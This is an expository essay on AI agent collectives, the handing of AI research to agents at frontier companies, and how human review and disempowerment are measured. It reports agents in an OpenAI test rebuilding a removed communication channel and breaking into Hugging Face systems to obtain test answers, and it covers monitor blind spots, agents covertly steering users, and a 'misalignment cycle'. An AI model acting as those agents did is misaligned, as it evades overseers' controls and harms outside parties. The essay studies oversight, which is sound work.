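The clearest evidence that agents can form norms by themselves comes from a laboratory experiment in which researchers controlled nearly all the conditions. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, had groups of language models play a naming game:

1. The researchers' program picks two agents at random.
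2. Each agent chooses one of ten letters without knowing what the other will choose.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent sees a record of its last five rounds, including its partners' choices, the next time it plays.

The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points. They didn't mention a wider group, and they offered no reward for group-wide agreement.

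Groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter anyway. Groups using three of the four models agreed by about the 15th round, while those using Llama-2-70b-Chat, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, at a similar speed.

Agents settle on a shared convention through a reinforcing loop. In a two-letter version of the game, agents based on Llama-3.1 kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a match in their first round, and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Once one letter is slightly ahead, more pairs match on it, so more agents keep it, and soon all of them use it.

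When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, groups always settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it. But some preferences appeared only in groups. When Llama-3.1 agents chose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time in the first round and 48.7% in the second, neither statistically different from chance, but 56.3% in the third.

The agents had begun to react differently to histories that were identical except that the two letters were swapped. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, with the same result, chose Q only 45% of the time. These figures would have been equal if the agents had treated the letters alike. The small preference for M then grew as agents met others that had already succeeded with it.

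A developer who tested a single agent's first choice would therefore find no preference, but could still release a group of agents that had a preference. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers need to test alignment in groups as well as in single models.

The researchers also tried to overturn established conventions by adding a committed minority of agents that always used the other letter. In similar experiments with people, about 25% of the group was enough. With language models, the necessary share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. The lowest share was a single agent in a group of 48, and the highest was 16 agents in a group of 24. Some Llama-3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

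These conventions pass the first part of the test, since nobody chose the winning letter. They hardly pass the second, because although a group could move to another letter, the agents could not change who met whom, how many points a match was worth or how much they remembered.

Most conventions lasted as long as the researchers kept the game going. They applied only to the players, who lost points for departing from them, and the researchers could end any convention by stopping the program. Changing one during the game could be much harder, as in the group that needed 16 dissenters. That would matter for a system that people couldn't switch off without serious harm.

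### Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents are supposed to post. Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026. Agents can post, comment, vote and join communities devoted to a topic. Most of them run on OpenClaw, open-source software that turns a language model into a personal assistant with access to its owner's computer.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days. They debated whether they were conscious, declared humanity obsolete and founded Crustafarianism, a religion with crustacean symbols. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the site later claimed to have over 2.8 million agents and 17,900 communities.

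Some of this looks like self-organisation. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for about a month. They found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on norms specific to their communities, and enforced those norms across community boundaries. This enforcement goes beyond the naming game, where agents lost points for a mismatch but could not correct one another.

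It is unclear how much of this the agents did by themselves. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the loop. But the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site then claimed, an average of 88 agents per account. Journalists at 404 Media found that people could also post directly as any agent, because the site had left its database unsecured.

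Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, every four hours for example, and then decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore measured how regular each agent's posts were, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between them by the average gap. A result of 0.3 means very even timing, while 2 means very erratic timing. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, the results were:

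| Timing of posts | Li's interpretation | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Regular (below 0.5) | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| In between (0.5 to 1) | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Irregular (above 1) | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

After the security failure became public, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. This made it possible to test whether irregular timing is a sign of an attentive owner, because agents with attentive owners should have returned first. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, far more than their overall share.

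This supports Li's method but leaves room for error. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts only when it finds a relevant discussion will post at irregular times without human help. A person can also tell an agent what to post on a regular schedule. Li found no link between timing and promotional content, so the percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

The evidence about Moltbook's most famous episodes is stronger. Li traced six viral phenomena to the first accounts that posted about them, and none had clearly started with an autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, the site's design had encouraged one, and one was mixed. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute separately found that several viral screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

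The agents also had few of the lasting relationships that hold an institution together. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that agents returned one another's comments 23 times less often than people do on social networks. About three-quarters of the agents first classed as autonomous had disappeared by the later part of the two-week study. Attention was also very uneven, with the top 10% of posts receiving 96.64% of all upvotes, according to earlier research cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026).

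Moltbook has outlasted the excitement about it, and Meta bought it in March 2026, but this only shows that a website owned by people can last. Nobody outside Moltbook had to follow its agents' norms, and its operators could take the site offline, reset every login and restrict particular agents. At one point four accounts, apparently a bot farm, were producing 32% of all comments. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

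### The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026 a group of about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. They proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

A group that large has to divide its work. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* argues that groups of agents face the same basic problems of organising as groups of people. It found that nearly all the failures in a catalogue drawn from 1,642 records of agents at work fitted those problems.

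OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of the run. It covers the decisions above the level of a group but says little about what happened inside one:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which problems to attempt | OpenAI's researchers |
| Which version of the problem each group received | OpenAI's researchers |
| When to move agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's researchers, after agents had solved a related problem |
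| Which ideas to pass between groups | OpenAI's researchers, who used its coding agent Codex to select and combine them |
| Which approach each group tried | OpenAI's researchers encouraged variety, but who chose each approach is unpublished |
| How agents within a group divided the work | Unpublished |
| Whether a group had leaders, reviewers or rules | Unpublished |

OpenAI has not said publicly who chose the structure inside the winning group. The agents could have invented it, or the company's engineers could have built it into the software.

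Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, favours the first explanation. He teaches management and had expected people to have to design teams of agents much as they design companies. The run changed his mind because OpenAI's own structure seemed thin and the agents within each group passed ideas back and forth on their own. That is a reasonable guess, but agents can exchange ideas freely even when an engineer has assigned their roles. Their starting instructions and a sample of their messages would probably settle the question.

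People were in charge, but nobody could have followed the discussion as it happened. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes in at most 88 hours, an average of more than eight a second. The researchers relied on Codex to find the ideas worth sharing, which gave an AI system some control over what the other groups saw. The winning group was among those that received this guidance.

OpenAI has not described any structure that lasted beyond the run. Nobody has to defer to the agents to accept the result either, because a mathematician can check the proof without trusting whoever wrote it. OpenAI also could have dissolved the groups, since it moved agents between problems and replaced the model behind them while they were working.

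### What an institution would need

An episode at OpenAI comes closer to what Meadows meant. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately formed a hierarchy with its own management rules, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Baronchelli, who co-wrote the naming game study, notes in the essay *AI: the swarm is here* that when OpenAI removed the agents' communication channel, they created another. The agents therefore changed their own structure in response to an attempt to stop them.

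The agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This harmed people outside the group, but the agents did not govern those people. They were trying to get the answers to the test, and Baronchelli sees no evidence that they had adopted a goal opposed to the one people gave them.

A tax office keeps its rules and records when its staff leave. It has recognised procedures for changing how it works, and people must pay what it demands even if they disagree. Groups of AI agents might soon be able to keep their own rules and records when individual agents leave. Baronchelli suggests that a lasting memory, a shared objective and somewhere to leave messages may be enough, in some settings, for a group to think and act collectively. These features would not oblige anyone outside the group to comply with its decisions.

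People could give AI agents' conventions authority by accepting the decisions based on them. Suppose a hospital lets agents from different departments negotiate the staff rota. The agents might settle on a convention that holiday requests made after noon wait until the following week. No manager chose this rule, and the agents have no legal power over nurses, but nurses would have to follow it because the hospital accepts the rota.

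Conventions can also affect people without anyone's approval. If AI recruitment agents came to favour a certain CV layout, applicants would soon learn to use it. The naming game suggests that a group could develop such a preference even if no single agent had it at first, so an employer might not find it by testing one agent. It also suggests that someone who controlled a few of the agents could sometimes change the convention for the whole group. However, choosing letters in a game is much simpler than making hiring decisions, and all the agents in each experimental group ran on the same model.

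The hospital could switch its agents off, as OpenAI and Moltbook's operators could, but wards would go unstaffed if nobody there could still draw up a rota. Few people would have suffered if Moltbook had stayed offline, so the ease of shutting it down is a poor guide to how easily people could dissolve a group of agents they had come to depend on.

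## Goals: who directs research inside AI companies

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem were working on a task that OpenAI's researchers had chosen. Whoever chooses what others work towards holds the goals position, third on Meadows's list. The people who direct research in AI companies have effects far outside those companies. Research they directed shaped the chatbot that drafted Kingsland's ordinance and the model that ranks posts on X, and the next round of research will shape the systems that replace them.

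In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue that the leading companies are passing all their AI research and development to their own AI agents. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where they work, calls this process Handoff. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) used the word to mean people handing over "significant decision-making power". The paper's November definition also covers routine work, so Handoff can now be well advanced while people still make every important decision.

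### The three parts of Handoff

Pistillo and colleagues divide Handoff into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. They then divide decisions into direction-setting and authorisation. Suppose a company wonders whether more mathematics in the training data would make its next model better at reasoning:

| Part | What it involves here |
|---|---|
| Doing the work | Writing the code, preparing the data and training small test models |
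| Reviewing the work | Checking the results, and checking that the agents did what they were asked |
| Direction-setting | Choosing this question over others, and choosing the experiments to answer it |
| Authorisation | Approving an expensive training run with the new data, or the release of the finished model |

The handoff is complete only when agents have both the ability and the authority to do all of this without people. In the narrow sense, the goals position is the role of setting research direction. The power to authorise work also matters, because a person who can refuse a training run can block a goal that someone else chose.

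Goal-setting also happens at different levels. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how employees' tasks change with experience. A new engineer fixes a broken export button, a more experienced one finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter. An agent that designs its own experiments sets goals, but only within a larger goal that somebody else chose.

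### Doing the work

By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Anthropic had put the share at more than 80% in May, and in the low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

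In November, OpenAI's research organisation ran AI agents for 5.7 workdays per human workday, up from 3.1 in September. Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as one agent workday, whatever the agent achieved. The November figure is about 46 hours, or roughly two agents running around the clock for every researcher at work that day.

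Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

The best outside evidence on whether agents speed up research comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration.

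Most of the gain came from agents helping researchers. According to a summary by Globaia, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind these findings.

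### What it means for AI to "lead"

Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from start to finish after a high-level request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. At the next level down, AI "collaborates": agents do large pieces of the work under close direction, and people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. More than 90% of the work was at that level or above, and Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

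A researcher who asks Claude whether more mathematics helps, and then accepts or rejects its answer, has therefore chosen the goal even though Claude led the task. Claude made many smaller choices, such as which test models to train and when to stop, and these can matter a good deal. If Claude tried only algebra problems and found no benefit, the company might abandon mathematics altogether without anyone considering geometry.

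In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) describes AI as making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take, when it moves from "collaborates" to "leads". The trend may be heading that way, but a task can count as AI-led even if AI doesn't make such decisions.

The 26% figure depends on AI judgments. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. If the rater tends to overestimate what Claude does, the true share could be well below 26%, but a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise.

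### Reviewing the work

People at Anthropic read very few of the transcripts of its AI agents' activity. AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human reader. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues calculate that agents produce 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore read no more than one in a million. At OpenAI, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the coding agents' transcripts went to people for review.

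Which transcripts people read matters more than how many. If 20 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts showed something serious, people reading 50 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing at least one of them. Anthropic instead uses automated filtering and AI summaries to find the most urgent cases, which should improve the odds greatly if the filter works. But the filter then has agenda control over what reviewers see, much as X's ranking does over what its users see.

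These figures cover dedicated safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, not what staff read in the course of their work. Engineers still direct and review the code that Claude writes, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. So the claim that people see less than 0.01% of what agents do is true only of safety review.

Employees are also finding it harder to keep up with agents' work by reading it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many employees have responded by building tools that show them what their agents are doing, and they spend their time watching those.

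No company could have people read every transcript. If each took ten minutes, reading a week's transcripts at Anthropic would take more than 200,000 full-time readers. Reading only the flagged ones would take about 400. A large company could pay for that, though it would be expensive and most of the flags might be false alarms, so the amount of human review is partly a spending decision.

AI review also has advantages. An automated reviewer at Anthropic reads proposed code changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs. A separate system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion agent decisions, or about 0.002%.

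This kind of review works well for bugs because most reviewers, human or AI, would agree that a bug is a fault. Pistillo and colleagues raise the possibility that AI monitors are less reliable where they share the blind spots of the agents they oversee. If two copies of a model both consider an unreliable test good enough, the second will approve the first one's work.

### Making the decisions

People still make the most consequential decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that people at the company still chose what its research should focus on and which findings to follow up, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Pistillo and colleagues agree that decision-making is the least advanced part of Handoff. They attribute the major go/no-go decisions to chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the officers in charge of companies'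 safety policies.

The report's executive summary says the rise to 26% means that companies are increasingly handing off high-level decisions, such as safety assessments and deployment. The definition of "leads" doesn't support this, and the body of the report contradicts it, so the body's more cautious account is more reliable.

Agents now direct some research at lower levels. In an Anthropic project published in April 2026, agents designed every experiment themselves while working on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored progress as a share of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours for about $18,000. But people had chosen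 the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

To test judgement more directly, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whose next step was better. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026.

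The researchers had chosen badly in all those cases, which biased the comparison in the models' favour. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An assistant with this record could help a researcher notice a mistake, but a company that let it overrule researchers would also lose many good decisions.

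Pistillo and colleagues write that AI companies expect to complete Handoff in 2027 or 2028. One of their two sources is OpenAI's September report, which sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI describes this researcher as working under human supervision, but Apollo defines Handoff as complete only when there is no human supervision, so OpenAI could meet its target without completing Handoff.

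Authorisation could become ineffective sooner than that. The executives who approve a model's release rely on reports of its test results, which AI agents now help to summarise, filter and analyse. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an executive who knows only what the summary contains has a low *E*, and the agent that wrote it may have effective authority over the release. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. People presumably would have chosen some of those options anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence.

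The supply of people who can make these decisions may also shrink. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before, and that hiring managers put more emphasis on judgement. But researchers have usually acquired judgement by doing junior work. A company can hire experienced people for a while, but if all its rivals do the same, fewer people will learn to choose research goals.

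### Amdahl's law and the last human step

Much of the pressure to delegate follows from simple arithmetic. Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, limits how much a process can gain when only part of it speeds up. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes this many times faster:

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours: 80 for the work itself, and 20 for people to review it (15) and make decisions (5). If agents do the work 100 times faster, the project takes 20.8 hours, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even if the agents worked instantly, the project would be at most five times faster, because people would still need their 20 hours.

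The table continues the example. It assumes that agents review and decide ten times faster than people do.

| | Work | Review | Decisions | Total hours | Projects per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 | 1 |
| Agents do the work | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| Agents also review it | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 7.3 | 13.7 |
| Agents also decide | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 35.7 |

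Human review and decisions take a fifth of the time at first, and 96% once agents do the rest of the work. After agents take over the review as well, the five hours of human decisions are more than two-thirds of the remaining time, so people look like the bottleneck even though they work as fast as before.

Each step saves fewer hours than the one before (79.2, then 13.5, then 4.5) but adds more finished projects per 100 hours (3.8, then 8.9, then 22). A company that wanted only to save on wages would have little reason to take the last step, but one racing its rivals would have a strong reason, especially if it believes that an early lead could last, as Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic does.

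Pistillo and colleagues also quote a finding by Wilmers and colleagues that Claude's sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Without the waiting, a session would finish in a fifth of the time. The slowdown for the company as a whole is probably smaller, since an employee can run several sessions at once and attend to one while the others wait.

Other bottlenecks would weaken the pressure. Training a model takes the same computing time whoever makes the decisions. If every project in the example also needed 20 hours on the company's chips, handing decisions to agents would cut the total from 27.3 hours to 22.8, making the company about 1.2 times faster instead of 2.6 times. People can also plan the next experiment while the current one is running. A day of human discussion before a training run that lasts weeks would slow the work very little.

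The pressure should therefore be stronger on small, frequent decisions than on large, rare ones. A company could let agents choose hundreds of experiments a day while its leaders still approve each major training run. This matches the present division of labour quite well, and gives some reason to think people could keep making the biggest decisions for a long time if they wanted to.

Companies can also relieve the bottleneck of human review without formally delegating the review to agents. A person can finish a 15-hour review in an hour and a half by reading a tenth of the material. The project then moves as fast as if agents had taken over the review, and the company can still report that a human approved it.

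### Whether review matters less than goals

Meadows ranks a system's goals above its balancing loops, such as human review, so losing the choice of goals should do more damage than losing review. Inside an AI company, though, the two are hard to separate.

A head of research might tell a group of agents to spend a third of their computing time on safety. If nobody checks, the head of research cannot know whether the agents did so, or whether the work they labelled as safety research was useful. The agents then determine what the company pursues, even though a person chose the goal. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the head of research has a goal but lacks a working control loop.

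Review also affects which goals people choose next. If agents report that a line of research has failed, its director will probably drop it, but someone who repeated one of the experiments might find that the agents had tested the idea badly. Review therefore works as an information flow as well as a balancing loop, and Meadows ranked information flows sixth.

Her order still has some merit, because whoever sets a company's goals also controls the budget for review. A chief executive who wants more human review can hire 400 reviewers or slow the agents down, while a reviewer who finds a problem cannot change the company's goals. But the chief executive has to know that review has become too weak, and may learn this only from reviewers.

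Meadows ranked places by how much a change there alters the whole system. The ranking doesn't show which parts must keep working for the others to have any effect. A captain's choice of port matters more than any single check of the ship's position, but without those checks the ship may end up somewhere else. The ranking is still a guide to where a change would have the most effect, but it is a poor guide to which losses people can tolerate. Human review can also decline first, while the same people go on choosing the goals.

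Pistillo and colleagues worry most about a reinforcing loop they call the misalignment cycle. Companies cannot yet guarantee that an agent pursues the goals its developers intended. If an agent with the wrong goals helps train and test its successor, it could pass those goals on, and a more capable successor could do the same. Human review works against this loop, but it gets harder as agents' work grows in volume and becomes more abstract. Pistillo and colleagues present no case in which such a cycle has changed a company's research direction. The loop could also reinforce good alignment. Anthropic thinks well-aligned models might find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop.

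Meadows ranked reinforcing feedback loops just above balancing ones as places to intervene in a system. If she is right, slowing the rate at which AI systems build their successors would do more to keep people in control than adding reviewers.

### The companies' reasons and safeguards

Both companies have reasons for automating research besides competition. OpenAI expects it to make advanced AI cheaper for people everywhere. It also hopes automated researchers will help solve alignment, protect critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. Anthropic expects great benefits for science and healthcare. If the same agents that speed up AI development also speed up safety research, a company that refused to use them could fall behind on both.

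Neither company supports full automation unconditionally. OpenAI writes that rapid self-improvement is not desirable just because research agents are useful, and that whether to go ahead must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. Anthropic thinks a slower pace would probably be good if everyone could adopt it. It argues that one company pausing alone would mainly change which company leads, but expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

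That position is reasonable, but hard for anyone to test. Anthropic's condition requires several companies in more than one country to stop together, and each to be able to confirm that the others have stopped. The company itself points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Until someone builds a verification system, Anthropic can sincerely hold this view and still speed up.

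Publishing figures on automation, oversight and computing power is a more immediate safeguard. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic released its first set in September to show the public and governments how fast AI development was moving. It also planned to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Pistillo and colleagues think voluntary disclosure will not be enough in the long run, partly because of the redactions in METR's assessment. They propose a government standard that would include tests of human reviewers.

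A company can also reserve certain decisions for people. Anthropic is considering requiring human review and approval of some decisions as agents take on more research, but by November it had not said which ones, according to Pistillo and colleagues. A published list would let outsiders notice if a decision was later removed, but they still would not know whether the reviewers would ever refuse approval.

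Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own loss figures. He wrote that companies must avoid AI self-improvement without human oversight, but that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make its agents much better at research without changing their loss.

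Pachocki's plan would reverse the order of Meadows's list in one respect. A company's leaders could still choose an ambitious goal, but how soon they could pursue it would depend on how good their monitoring was.

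## Counting AI use and testing human review

Pachocki's limits would depend on how well people can monitor AI, but most published figures measure only how much people use it. These figures include the share of businesses that have adopted AI, the share of a company's code that AI writes and the share of its research that AI leads. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, collects indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society to watch for gradual disempowerment. Such counts are easy to collect and repeat, but they are weak evidence of who is in control.

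### What adoption rates measure

Estimates of how many businesses used AI in 2026 range from about a fifth to nearly nine in ten. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 17% to 20% for December 2025 to May 2026, based on a survey that represents businesses of all sizes. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September, based on transactions by businesses that use the payments company Ramp (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). The highest estimate comes from a McKinsey survey in which more than a third of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

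Estimates of AI use also depend on whether they weight firms by employment. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers. The wording of the question matters too. Willison (2026) notes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that in November 2025 the bureau stopped asking only about AI used to produce goods or services and began asking about any business function. The reported rate jumped, but the figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

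Even an accurate adoption rate would not measure influence. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten had seen no effect on jobs or productivity at their firm. Limited use can also be very influential. Lee Spell drafted Kingsland's ordinances on a free ChatGPT account, so a count of payments for AI would have missed it.

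Another problem with counts inside AI companies, Pistillo and colleagues point out, is that some will soon stop being informative. Once AI writes more than 90% of a company's code, that share can rise by less than ten percentage points, whatever happens to human control. The volume of AI output has no such limit, but it is just as hard to interpret. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the text that OpenAI's agents generated on the Navier–Stokes problem. People therefore can't supervise the agents by reading everything they write, but could still control them in other ways.

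### Use that empowers people

A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, makes the more basic objection that many proposed measures do not distinguish between uses of AI that empower people and those that disempower them. People who have AI write all their code may have lost nothing important, and many will be glad of the help. One reader replied with the example of a musical instrument, which lets a composer work with sounds that the human voice could hardly produce. A pianist who plays eight hours a day depends heavily on the piano but has not lost control to it.

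To interpret usage figures better, the post suggests interviewing people who use AI in a particular job and applying formal definitions of power, which roughly measure how much a person could bring about. These definitions can mislead, because someone with a remote control for the universe is not very powerful if they don't know what the buttons do. One sign of disempowerment is that people can no longer predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more control than one who picks the best of twenty generated images.

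People could also report whether they feel disempowered, or an examiner could test whether they are rubber-stamping AI decisions. A large study of conversations with Claude gives a reason to be careful with self-reports.

### What conversations with Claude show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer service, Claude.ai, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the paper's four authors, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

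A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases |
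|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only Claude to say what is right | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about 1 in 5,600, they had taken an action that did not fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and later regretting it. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

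The results by topic support the objection to usage counts. About 40% of conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those showed moderate or severe potential for any distortion. Less than 8% of conversations concerned relationships and lifestyle, but about 8% of those showed that potential. Counting conversations would therefore give the most weight to a use with very little of this risk.

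Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users also received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. That share fell below average when users had acted against their values, but it stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. So people's own reports are least reliable when they hold false beliefs.

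In the same set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. One possible explanation is that as models improve, users complain less about simple failures, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those they rate.

The exact rates are uncertain. In a check against human raters, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would pass that check if no more than one in twenty was severe. Severe cases are also so rare that if the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases of distorted belief it counted.

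The study's most important limit is that it observed individual users, not institutions. Privacy rules confined the researchers to single conversations, so they could not follow a person over time or a decision through an office. If Spell had used Claude for the water ordinance, the transcript would have shown an official answering "yes" to a few helpful offers about a technical subject, and the first model might have screened it out. The transcript would not have shown whether the council examined the fees. The definition also leaves out the loss of a skill unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values, so a rules office whose staff had forgotten how to draft rules could score well.

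### Planting known flaws

A tester can check whether an institution can still control its AI systems by giving its staff work they ought to reject. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws in the work of an AI company's agents, such as a code change with a hidden way into the system. The tester then counts how many flaws get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The tester must be able to withdraw every planted flaw before it does any damage.

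Pistillo and colleagues cite two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fictitious weapons into the live X-rays that airport screeners watch, and records how often they notice. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside those from real patients, or face sanctions. Only the examiner knows what the test samples contain.

Apollo has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in real records of agents' work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a similar test of the human reviewers who back up those monitors. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Google DeepMind's argument that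 its systems were safe. The argument assumed that people would oversee AI at least as well as they oversee employees, which, according to the paper, the company had "asserted, not demonstrated".

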